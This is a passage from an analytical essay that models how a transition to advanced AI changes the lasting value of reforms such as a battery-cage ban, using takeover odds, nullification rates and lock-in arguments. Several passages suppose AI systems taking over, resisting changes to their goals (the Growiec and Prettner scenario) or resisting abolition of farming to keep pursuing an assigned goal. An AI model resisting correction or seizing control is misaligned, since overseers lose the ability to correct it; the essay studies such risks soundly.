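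Even 0.38% is not the r0 of any particular reform, because it leaves out repeal and later passage, the usual ways a law stops making a difference. It also includes the chance of an economic break, which may make a law's effects harder to forecast without erasing them (a law passed in 1920 could easily have outlasted the 1930s). For the cage ban in the earlier examples, r0 might be roughly 1%, made up of 0.2% for repeal, 0.8% for later passage and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI.

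That figure might be too low for the first few years. A defeated measure can come back quickly while its supporters still have volunteers and public attention, and one that narrowly passed may face an immediate attempt at repeal. If the transition is close, r0 only has to cover those early years, so an average over a century could mislead.

### How much the arrival date matters

Two views from November 2026 show how widely expectations differ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. The argument starts from mathematics, where in three years AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI will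 improve similarly at AI research, because that work also rewards persistence on well-defined problems, and that automated research will then make years of progress in one year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that last step. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of computing power can keep improving AI research for long enough to cause an explosion in capabilities. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

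These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and the transition in the model is a change in the world, which might lag by some years. Still, taking them at face value puts the transition about four or fourteen years away. The surviving share is e^(−r0T), which gives:

| Pre-transition rate r0 | Share left in 2030 | Share left in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 96% | 87% |
| 5% | 82% | 50% |
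| 35% (halving about every two years) | 25% | 0.7% |

For a reform that fades at 1% a year, a ten-year difference in when capable AI arrives changes the surviving share only from 0.96 to 0.87. Adding a five-year lag between capable AI and a changed world lowers these shares to 0.91 and 0.83. If the transition instead has a constant chance of arriving each year, with a median date of 2040, there is an 83% chance that it arrives before a nullifying event. These differences matter little compared with the uncertainty in q, for which reasonable guesses differ by factors of ten or more.

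The transition date matters more for how much good the reform does before the transition, which rises from 3.9 units to 13.1 if the transition comes in 2040 instead of 2030. It also matters a great deal for anything that becomes outdated quickly, as the last row of the table shows.

The newer forecasts also change Clancy's result. A median of 2040 corresponds to a yearly chance of about 5%, three times the figure that Clancy used. At that rate, the current regime has only a 2% chance of lasting the 74 years that science needs, so benefits that Clancy counted at 22% of their full value when they begin would count at 2%. Anyone who accepts these forecasts and still wants to fund science for its long-run benefits needs an argument that q is above zero.

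### Three arguments for a pass-through near zero

Many people who fund or run charities now argue that AI makes most other work pointless. The argument has three versions, and each makes a different claim about a and b, the chances of reaching the good attractor with and without the reform.

It helps to split q into parts. Let m be the chance that AI takes over or kills everyone, so that the reform makes no difference. Let u be the chance, if that does not happen, that the issue is still open, meaning that the reform could affect how it turns out. Let d be how much the reform changes the chance of a good outcome when the issue is open. Then

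q = (1 − m)·u·d

For example, if m is 20%, u is 20% and d is 5 percentage points, q is 0.008. This way of splitting q is illustrative, not a published formula, but it shows clearly which claims matter.

**Aligned AI will solve it.** If AI becomes extremely capable and is aligned with human interests, it might cure malaria and make meat without animals, whatever campaigners do now. In the model, b rises towards a, because the good outcome happens even without the reform. The issue is rarely open, so u is close to zero.

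One reply is that several years of benefit before AI solves the problem are still worth having. That is true, but it doesn't change q, because those years belong to the value before the transition. A better reply is that inventing a solution is only part of solving a problem. Somebody also has to build factories, change laws and persuade people to use the product, and other people may resist. No industry makes money from malaria, so a superhuman drug designer would face little organised opposition. But meat producers can use AI to lower their own costs, lobby against substitutes and advertise. On this argument, u should be higher for factory farming than for malaria.

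The outcome also depends on what the AI is aligned with. Most people today say they dislike cruelty to animals but buy the products of factory farms anyway. An AI that served their preferences as shoppers might make those farms cheaper and larger, while one that helped them reason about their values might help to close them. Both would be aligned in some sense. This reply seems strong, and it changes q, because an AI that does what people want would not necessarily end factory farming.

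Some animal advocates reject the idea that a world transformed by AI would still have farms and lobbyists. They argue that general AI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, including politics, so there is no reason to expect the lobbies of 2026 to keep any power. They also argue that a civilisation able to build self-replicating spacecraft could produce eggs without hens. On this view, factory farming can survive only if AI progress stalls and the transition never comes. If that is right, u is almost zero for any farming law, and so is q.

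This view is probably right about the direction. People who imagine superhuman AI and then assume that retail chains and farm subsidies will carry on as before have not taken their own premise seriously. But it is stated with too much certainty for a period nobody has seen. If humans survive, many of the people alive afterwards will be the same people as before, with the same taste for familiar food. Some might keep farms going out of nostalgia, or because a law written during the transition protects traditional ways of life. Predictions of total change have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, thrown back into barbarism or united under a single government. Nuclear weapons did transform warfare, but conventional armies and diplomacy still mattered. It therefore seems reasonable to lower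 u a long way for farming laws, perhaps to a few per cent, but not to zero.

**Misaligned AI will destroy us.** In this case, a falls towards b, and m rises in the formula. The reform may be in force just before the transition, but if AI then kills everyone, the outcome is the same with or without the reform.

This argument is weaker than its subject suggests, because q shrinks only in proportion to 1 − m. Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction from unaligned AI lowers q by a tenth, and a 50% chance of takeover halves it. To reduce q by a factor of ten, the risk has to reach 90%, and someone who believes that has good reason to work on little else. Below that level, the usual reply that a reform is still worth having in the worlds that avoid disaster is sound. Another common reply is that nuclear war would also wipe out the value of most projects, yet few people think everyone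 should drop everything to prevent it. That is a fair point about consistency, but the risk of nuclear war before the transition is part of r0 and doesn't affect q.

Some bad outcomes leave people and farms in existence. For example, a dictator who used AI to hold power permanently might also expand factory farming without limit. If earlier laws or norms could make that expansion less likely, such futures increase u, and an analyst who treats them the same as extinction will set q too low.

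The third argument is that AI will change institutions, prices and values so thoroughly that nobody can say which of today's projects will help, so it would be better to save money, keep options open and choose again after the transition. In the model, this means the sign of a − b is unknown.

Defenders of present work sometimes argue that if the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out, and the original plan is still the best bet. In that case q is zero, and the plan has to be judged by what it achieves before the transition. Defenders also argue that a movement that pauses will lose its staff and expertise, and that work on AI faces the same uncertainty. Both are reasonable objections to waiting, but neither is a reason to raise q for any particular reform.

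Evidence that one direction is likelier than the other does change q. Suppose that in open cases there is a 60% chance that a reform improves the odds by 5 percentage points and a 40% chance that it worsens them by 5. Then d is only 1 point. A reform might worsen the odds if, for example, a charter that forbids anyone to alter an animal's genes prevents breeders from producing hens that feel less pain. Similarly, an AI told to reduce the suffering of farmed animals might resist the abolition of farming, because without farms it could no longer pursue its goal. General commitments, such as a duty to consider the interests of every sentient being, seem less likely to backfire in this way than detailed rules about hens.

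### Finding something that reaches across

The more cautious writers on animals and AI therefore ignore any effect after the transition unless someone can give a specific reason to expect it, which sets q at zero by default. For instance, a restaurant chain's promise to buy only cage-free eggs depends on the chain, the eggs and the cages continuing to exist. If the whole economy is under new management, the new managers could easily justify dropping the promise.

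They also suggest discounting ordinary projects for the chance that AI makes them obsolete. A simple version assumes a 10% chance each year that the world changes too much for the project to matter, and an even simpler one ignores everything after ten years. For a reform with r0 at 1% and a yearly value of 1, the first rule gives 9.1 units and the second gives 9.5, compared with 100 if AI never comes. Both rules already account for AI's arrival, so they too can't be combined with a separate T and q.

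Zero is a sensible default for q because a careless guess can badly distort the estimate. If surviving effects last a million years on average and the transition is ten years away, a q of 0.0001 adds about 90 units, nearly ten times what the reform achieves before the transition. A q of −0.0001 subtracts the same amount. An analyst who can't tell which value is closer to the truth doesn't know whether the reform does good or harm overall.

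The rule leaves room for work with a clear route through the transition, and the clearest route is to influence the transition itself. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* names lowering the risk of AI takeover as one way to affect the long-term future. If a set of safeguards would cut that risk from 20% to 19%, and developers are still using them when it matters, the difference a − b is 0.01 by construction. There is no need for a long explanation of how the safeguards' effect might last, because their purpose is to change which attractor the world enters.

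This kind of work faces a different problem, obsolescence. A safety technique designed for the AI models of 2026 may be useless for those of 2030, so its r0 might be 35% a year or more. At 35%, about a quarter of its effect would be left in 2030 and less than 1% in 2040. On strategy, Forethought similarly observes that detailed plans that rely on current techniques look most valuable if AI comes soon. It adds that such work builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI comes later. The technique and the community should have separate values of r0, since the technique may fade in two years and the community in twenty.

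Animal advocates have some comparable options. They can try to change the written principles on which companies train their models, hoping that later developers copy the text. This fails if a new training method makes such documents irrelevant, or if customers complain and the company reverses the change. Advocates can also watch for decisions that might lock in bad practices, such as a treaty that protects all historical methods of farming, or a programme to buy surplus meat that automated officials keep running after people have stopped eating meat. Blocking such a decision could have a large q, but somebody has to identify it first, and few people have looked for decisions of this kind.

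### A pass-through for a cage ban

The following estimate applies these arguments to a national ban on battery cages. The good attractor is a lasting order whose rules protect animals. Every number is an illustrative judgement, listed separately so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it and keep the rest. Here d has two parts: the chance that whoever writes the new rules draws on existing law, and the net change in the odds if they do.

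| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI does not take over (1 − m) | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that the treatment of animals is still open (u) | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that the new rules draw on existing law | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Net change in the chance of a good outcome | −2 points | +5 points | +20 points |
| Pass-through q | −0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

The low case uses the sceptics' assumptions throughout. Loss of control is as likely as not, the ban almost certainly has no effect on whether farming ends or continues, and the new order's rules are written from scratch. If old laws do influence those rules, they are slightly more likely to lock in a modest standard than to lead to a stronger one.

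In the middle case, farming is usually obsolete after the transition. If it isn't, there is a one in four chance that existing statutes influence the new rules, perhaps because the systems that enforce those rules start from the old legal code. The ban then raises the chance of a good outcome by 7 percentage points because it serves as a precedent, and lowers it by 2 because its low standard may limit later rules, for a net gain of 5. The estimate might be higher for the first country to ban cages and lower for the thirtieth.

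The high case assumes a slower and more orderly transition in which governments keep most of their existing law. Even then, the new rules draw on existing law only half the time, so a single country's ban shifts the odds in open cases by an average of 10 points, and q is slightly below the 0.05 used in earlier examples. That value simplified the arithmetic but looks optimistic for a single farming law.

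The ban is worth 9.4 units in the low case, 28 in the middle case and 417 in the high case if the transition is ten years away, r0 is 1%, the ban's effects are worth 1 unit a year throughout, and surviving effects last 10,000 years on average. Without AI, it would have been worth 100. Under the break-even condition found earlier, the transition adds value only if r1 is below q·r0. This requires r1 to be below one in 50,000 a year in the middle case and below about one in 2,200 in the high case. In the low case, no value of r1 is small enough.

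Raising the middle case's chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 60% halves q, to 0.001. If instead factory farming almost never survives, so that the issue is open 1% of the time rather than 20%, q falls to 0.0001. If the good and bad precedents cancel, q is zero. For this law, the chance of an AI takeover therefore matters less than whether factory farming survives and whether anyone will consult the old rules.

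The value formula is linear in q, so the right q to use is the average rather than the middle value, provided that q and r1 are independent. Someone who gives the high case only a 10% chance and divides the rest equally between the other two gets an average q of 0.0054, almost three times the middle value. More than four-fifths of that average comes from the high case.

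## Choosing the nullification rate after the transition

An effect that gets through the transition is worth q·v1/r1, so even a perfect estimate of q would leave most of the uncertainty about that value. Published arguments about how stable the world will be after the transition support annual values of r1 from above 1% to below one in ten million. The disagreement is mainly about which dangers and which ordinary causes of change will persist after advanced AI arrives.

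### Why no data fix the rate

Waiting for evidence would help little in choosing the rate. If the rate is 3/n a year, the chance of n years passing without a nullifying event is e^(−3), or about 5%. Thirty years without such an event after the transition would therefore be strong evidence only against rates above 10% a year. Equally strong evidence against rates above one in a million a year would take three million years without one.

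Historical comparisons suggest very different rates. The laws in the earlier examples lose their effect at about 1% a year. Civilisation has lasted roughly 6,000 years, which suggests that events that end it occur at a rate of perhaps one in 6,000 a year. A typical species lasts one to ten million years, which suggests a rate of one in a million a year or less. Choosing between these rates means deciding which features of the past will continue after the transition, and people disagree about that.

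Dividing r1 into parts makes the arguments easier to compare. Let c be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for the reform to affect. Let α1 be the yearly chance that a surviving world leaves the good state for the bad one, and β1 the chance that it moves the other way. Then

r1 = c + α1 + β1

so r1 is never smaller than its largest part. Writers on extinction mostly estimate c. They can show that r1 is high, but a low c doesn't make r1 low. A peaceful civilisation that thought afresh about animals every century would have a c near zero and still have an r1 of around 1% a year for any law about hens.

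### The case for a very low rate

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument for tiny values of α1 and β1. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's essay on path-dependence summarises and builds on the paper.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal exactly. Written constitutions leave gaps, and later judges fill them with their own views. Officials could instead consult a stored AGI, or an emulation of a founder's mind, on each new case and get the answer the founders' own system would have given. Digital error correction would keep the stored copy exact for millions or even billions of years.

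It would also have to keep the same goals. To check for drift, the institution could reload the original system, as in Forethought's example of the constitution. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them argue, or take a majority vote. If nine systems each have a 10% chance of having drifted, and they drift independently, the chance that most have drifted is only about 1 in 1,100. But similar systems might all be swayed by the same persuasive argument. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could keep such arguments away from its systems, in the extreme by halting progress in philosophy.

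Finally, the institution would have to survive. Once it had uncontested economic and military dominance, its loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else, and it could easily watch for rival armies or weapons. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, and machines that didn't depend on the sun for energy could keep running through that. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, which might be stronger, and eventually running out of usable energy.

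Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, and their best guess is that a dominant one could stay dominant. They assume that somebody has solved the alignment problem and that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set the institution up. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to set one up, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders could never change.

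If such an institution had a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of failure would be about one in ten million. That would be α1 for a norm written into its goals. r1 would be as low only if a world without the norm were just as unlikely to adopt it, which might not be the case. If careful moral reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions, a civilisation that began without the norm would eventually adopt it, and the difference would disappear. Finnveden and colleagues think this is possible. If it's true, only institutions that refused to do certain kinds of philosophy would preserve their differences.

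William MacAskill's Forethought essay describes several ways that regimes or values could last, not all of which require a world government. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it would not need to spy on them. People may also gain the power to make their own beliefs permanent, so a zealot could ensure that he never lost his faith. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. That could preserve many groups' values at once, and a norm about animals would last wherever the first settlers had brought it.

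MacAskill also explains how a short period of control could become a long one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. This could work even if each stage were unreliable. If each stage had a 10% chance of failing, the government would still have a 17% chance of being in power after a million years, or about seventeen stages. If it faced a 10% risk of losing power every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. The first calculation assumes that securing the next half-million years is no harder than securing the next twenty, which nobody has shown.

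MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction and AI takeover. On the simplest reading, the future either becomes completely settled this century or stays as open as it is now, which would mean roughly a one-in-three chance that it becomes settled. So even a leading advocate of the low rate seems to think that rate is less likely than not. An r1 of one in a million a year is reasonable for the low case because it leaves some room for unforeseen failures.

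### The case for a high rate

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether extinction risk will fall to a low level at all. He starts with a model in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk, r. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth if r is 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f·v, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same half a century as halving a 2% risk, because the larger cut in risk protects a future that is worth proportionally less. Someone who believes both that risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore also believe that risk will fall later.

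Thorstad works out how far and how soon. If the risk is r for N centuries and r_L from then on, the action is worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v·(1 − r_L)/r_L

The first term can never exceed f·v, so any astronomical value must come from the second term. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%. Thorstad's rates are per century, and the second column converts them to yearly rates.

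| Later risk per century | Later risk per year | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

For the action's value to approach astronomical levels, the risk has to fall about two-thousandfold, from 20% to 0.01% a century, within a few centuries. Even then, the action is worth only 160 times as much as the present century, so astronomical value also requires later centuries to be worth much more than this one. If AI ends the danger at all, it will probably do so within decades, so for the AI transition, the size of the fall is harder to achieve than the speed.

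Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall too weak. One reason is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as those countries' governments have now. Another reason is that people will settle other planets. Like Tarsney, Thorstad thinks this would help mainly against natural disasters, and Ord puts natural extinction risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. The distance between stars might eventually protect people from man-made dangers too, but only after many millennia.

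The time-of-perils hypothesis also needs a strong positive argument, because few quantities rise, fall to almost nothing and then stay there for ever. Its defenders reply that a high risk lasting for many centuries would be odd too. They say that someone who woke from a long sleep in the 41st century would hardly expect the world to be as dangerous as it is today. But that person would already know that humanity had survived, which is itself evidence that the risk was low.

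Thorstad notes that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage such risks, but he leaves that argument aside because it raises too many further questions. His paper shows that growing wisdom and space settlement can't justify a low r1, so anyone who assumes one has to justify it by the effects of AI itself. Because the paper leaves those effects aside, it doesn't show that r1 is high after an AI transition.

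If AI does not help and the risk stays at 20% a century, c is 0.22% a year. Adding 1% a year for repeal and later passage would give the cage ban an r1 of about 1.2% a year.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than that. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, thinks is at least ten times too high. The reply also quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain that humans will or won't survive for a billion years. At a constant risk of one in a million a year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−1,000), effectively zero. Anyone who agrees with Beckstead therefore has to give some weight to values of c far below any in Thorstad's table.

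Danger might also rise after the transition. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes over all important decisions and at first shares human goals. In their scenario, the economy grows by perhaps 20% to 30% a year as computing hardware and robots accumulate. This growth has unforeseen side effects, such as new weapons, slow poisons, or despair among people with nothing useful to do. A human government would eventually notice and spend more on safety, but this AI fixed its goals before anyone knew of the danger and resists changing them.

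In one version, the yearly extinction hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, the hazard after t years is ε·g·t, and humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

√(π / (2·ε·g))

Growiec and Prettner don't estimate ε. If ε is, for illustration, 0.0001 and growth is 30% a year, the hazard is 0.3% a year after a century and 3% a year after a millennium, and humanity lasts 229 years on average. At 1.75% growth, their figure for a world without an AI takeover, the average is about 950 years.

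The formula can't hold for long, since 30% growth for a century would multiply consumption by ten trillion. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that rises towards a ceiling. With their settings and 30% growth, the hazard nears the ceiling within about forty years, after which c stays roughly constant at that level. In their good scenario, by contrast, the AI's goals remain open to correction and the extinction risk from AI is zero.

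This conflicts with the case for lock-in. An inability to revise goals keeps α1 low in Finnveden and colleagues' institutions, but here it makes c rise. They would presumably answer that a dominant institution will look for threats to its survival. That seems right, but it's much less reassuring about harm to people or animals that the institution's goals don't mention, because nothing in the institution would treat that harm as a problem to fix.

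### Danger that depends on the level of technology

Two economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take a position between these, in which danger may rise for a while and then fall. They let the hazard depend on how advanced technology is. Write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the yearly hazard at that level. Adding up the hazard over all time gives

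X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and humanity avoids catastrophe for ever with probability e^(−X). The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator. If progress is twice as fast at every level, civilisation spends half as long at each one, and X halves. A world that stopped at today's level would face today's hazard for ever and would eventually succumb. If the hazard never falls far enough at higher levels, X is infinite and speed makes no difference.

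They expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises while societies are poor and falls once they are rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

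With the simulation's inputs, the formula for the eventual decline gives 0.4% a year, so the hazard would take almost six centuries to fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. The rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate. If AI made technology grow ten times faster from now on, the same fall would take about 58 years, X would drop from 0.43 to at most 0.043, and the chance of survival would rise to about 96%. The figures for faster growth are an illustrative extension and assume that safety policy keeps up.

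Thorstad calls an earlier version of this model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has doubts about it. In that version, consumption drove the danger, while most people who worry about extinction fear technologies such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now make technology the source of danger and believe this answers the criticism.

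Thorstad's other objection still has force. The model assumes that governments choose the best policy, but safety from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. According to the paper, a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse its result. The paper also shows that if protective measures improve only as calendar time passes, faster technological progress can make catastrophe certain when humanity could otherwise have survived. This matters a great deal for AI, because it will probably speed up research more than lawmaking.

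For someone who finds the model broadly convincing, 0.01% a year (one in 10,000) is a reasonable middle value for c, and Ng's criticism of Stern leads to a similar figure. The same value is adequate for r1 only when a surviving world would be slow to undo the intervention's effects or to reach them by another route. For the cage ban, with the middle q of 0.002, the transition adds value only if r1 is below one in 50,000 a year, so 0.01% is too high.

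### Calendar years and years' worth of change

A nullification rate has to be stated per unit of time, such as a year, and AI may change how much happens in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

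The estimate that a law has a nullification rate of 1% a year comes from a world changing at its ordinary speed. If laws lose their effect mainly because the world changes around them, it is better to measure the rate per ordinary year's worth of change. When ten years' worth of change happens in each calendar year, the law's nullification rate is then 10% per calendar year.

| Calendar years | Years' worth of change | Share left at 1% per calendar year | Share left at 1% per year's worth of change |
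|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 30 | 300 | 74% | 5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |

The law lasts 100 calendar years on average in the third column and 10 in the fourth. At one unit of value per calendar year, its later value falls from 100 to 10. But if the beneficiaries are digital minds that experience ten years in each calendar year, v1 is also ten times higher, and the later value is 100 again. An analyst can measure time in calendar years or in years of experience, as long as v1 and r1 use the same unit.

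Faster technological progress changes the annual risk from some hazards but not from others, such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts all natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. For man-made hazards, they distinguish risk that comes from being at a certain level of technology from risk that comes from each new step. The table shows a century's worth of change, which carries a 20% risk at the ordinary pace, compressed into ten years.

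| Source of the danger | Yearly hazard at ordinary pace | Yearly hazard at ten times the pace | Total risk at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent at a dangerous level | 0.22% | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| Each new step | 0.22% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Each new step, twice as risky when rushed | 0.22% | 4.5% | 36% |

Faster progress can therefore cut the total risk by nine-tenths, leave it unchanged or nearly double it. The last row is a concern because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, technology can speed up without people thinking faster or institutions changing their timetables. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect human minds and institutional schedules to slow decisions down. The last row's assumption that the risk of each step doubles is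 an illustrative guess.

The faster pace must also end at some point, because there are only so many important things to discover. If K years' worth of change remain and the nullification rate is 1% per year's worth of change, the share of an effect that survives all of it is e^(−K/100), however quickly the change happens. That share is 37% if a century's worth of change remains and 0.7% if five centuries' worth does. An analyst whose estimate of q already covers this period of faster change should apply r1 only after it ends, since otherwise the same changes count against the reform twice.

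### The shape of the rate over time

A constant r1 implies that the nullification rate falls once, at the transition, and then stays the same. That fits a world in which one event, such as the adoption of a worldwide constitution enforced by AI, removes nearly all the old causes of change. Evidence for a constant rate would include one coalition controlling most of the world's computing power and weapons, and tests showing that AI systems keep their goals through long periods of learning. Methods for checking the goals of a rival's military AI would also count, because they could make a permanent treaty between several powers enforceable.

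Danger might instead fall and later return. People will probably invent other destructive technologies, and today's reckless leaders will not be the last. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. Even rare dangerous periods set a minimum for r1. One century with a 20% extinction risk in every 10,000 years adds about one in 45,000 to the average yearly rate, however safe the other centuries are. Muñoz Morán's alternating eras of high and low risk can model this case. A return of danger is more likely if rival powers persist after the transition, or if research keeps producing weapons nobody predicted.

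Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and lock-in escape velocity both imply a gradual decline in the nullification rate. Evidence for such a decline would be safety spending that grows faster than income, serious accidents that become rarer even as dangerous technologies spread, and political settlements that each last longer than the one before. If the opposite happens in the first decades after the transition, and governments neglect safety to keep up with their rivals even as they grow richer, assuming a gradual decline would be hard to defend.

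The remaining possibility is a short period of upheaval followed by stability, like the roulette ball in Forethought's comparison. MacAskill argues that those in power would have strong reasons to secure their position during the upheaval. A nullification rate of 10% a year for ten years, then one in a million a year, would model this. Apart from the value produced during that decade, the result is the same as multiplying q by 0.37 and using the low rate from the start. This pattern would be more plausible if research surged and then ran out of discoveries, especially if temporary emergency powers became permanent during the surge.

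For a transition driven by AI, the short unstable phase seems the best starting assumption, because most of the mechanisms that could make r1 very low would come about through a burst of rapid change. The main alternative is that dangerous periods return. A rate of one in a million requires that they almost never do, and a few calm decades after the transition would be very weak evidence of that. Before the transition, the most useful evidence is probably whether AI systems keep their goals under further training and whether governments can act as quickly as the technology changes.

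## Testing how far the answer moves with the post-transition rate

The arguments about life after the transition are consistent with a post-transition rate, r1, anywhere from 1% to one in ten million a year. An estimate based on a single value doesn't show whether another value in that range would change the conclusion. The analyst therefore has to calculate the intervention's value across the whole range, then repeat the calculation with other assumptions about how long the future lasts and how fast value grows.

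### Varying the rate and the horizon

The first step is to hold all the other inputs constant and lower r1 by a factor of ten at a time. Equal steps would test too few low rates. Of a hundred evenly spaced rates from 0.01% to 1%, ninety are above 0.1% and none is below 0.01%, where much of the disagreement lies.

The table does this for the middle case of the cage ban, with the transition ten years away, r0 at 1%, q at 0.002 and a yearly value of 1 throughout. The columns differ in how long after the transition the analyst keeps counting value.

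| Post-transition rate r1 | Total, counting 1,000 years | Total, counting 1 million years | Total, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1% | 10.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.01% | 11.2 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.3 | 190 | 190 |
| 1 in a million | 11.3 | 1,150 | 1,820 |
| 1 in ten million | 11.3 | 1,730 | 18,100 |

In the last column, the first tenfold cut in r1 adds only 17% to the total, while the last one multiplies it by almost ten. The first cut adds little because, at 1% a year, nearly all of the ban's value comes before the transition, where r1 has no effect. How much r1 matters near any chosen value depends on the share of the total that comes after the transition. If that share is w, lowering r1 by 1% raises the total by about w times 1%. The share is 2% in the top row, 65% at a rate of 0.01% and more than 99% at one in a million.

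The second column varies little because it counts only the first 1,000 years. An effect that would last 10,000 years on average and one that would last ten million both survive most of that period, so their calculated values are similar. If yearly value is constant, the horizon must be about 4.6/r1 years to capture 99% of the value. For a rate of one in ten million per year, that is 46 million years.

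A known weakness of one-at-a-time tests is that the importance of each input depends on where the analyst has fixed the others. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how technological civilisations collapse and recover over a thousand years, applies such a test to seven scenarios prone to collapse. The rate of outside catastrophes is the most important input in only one of them, where those catastrophes, rather than resource exhaustion, cause most of the collapses. Someone who had tested only the other six might have concluded that this rate mattered little. The same problem arises with the cage ban, where an analyst who started with q at zero would find that r1 made no difference.

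### Why growth makes the rate matter more

So far we have assumed that the yearly value is constant, which makes a surviving effect worth v1/r1. Dividing r1 by ten makes the effect last ten times as long on average and so multiplies its value by ten.

Suppose instead that the yearly value grows with the cube of time. This is a natural assumption for a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions, because the volume it occupies grows as a sphere does. Write the yearly value as k·t³, where k is a constant. The expected value of a surviving effect is then

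∫ k·t³·e^(−r1·t) dt, from zero to infinity

Substituting x = r1·t, which measures time in units of the effect's average life, turns t³ into x³/r1³ and dt into dx/r1. The integral becomes k/r1⁴ times the integral of x³·e^(−x). This second integral equals 6, so the value is 6k/r1⁴. Cutting r1 tenfold now multiplies the value by 10,000. The effect lasts ten times as long, and a typical year of it is worth a thousand times as much because the civilisation has had ten times as long to grow in each of three dimensions.

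For the cage ban, growth of this kind might mean that every new settlement adopts the first one's rules on animals. Suppose the difference is worth 1 unit a year just after the transition, 2 units a year after a thousand years and 9 after two thousand, which fits the formula 1 + (t/1,000)³. With no limit on the horizon, the total is still 9.7 when r1 is 1%, but it is 109,000 when r1 is 0.01% and about 10^17 when r1 is one in ten million. The totals at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 10^16, compared with about 1,900 when value is flat.

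A 1,000-year horizon would also hide this, because most of the growth comes after year 1,000. The total could never exceed 11.8, compared with 11.3 without growth.

Growth in value also makes errors in q matter less relative to errors in r1. If value is flat, overestimating q by a factor of ten distorts the result as much as underestimating r1 by a factor of ten, but under cubic growth q would have to be overestimated by a factor of 10,000 to match that error in r1. Refining q is then less useful than it looks, unless there is a real chance that q is zero or negative.

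### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney built one model of each kind and ran both over a wide range of nullification rates. These rates cover both the loss of civilisation and its replacement by another.

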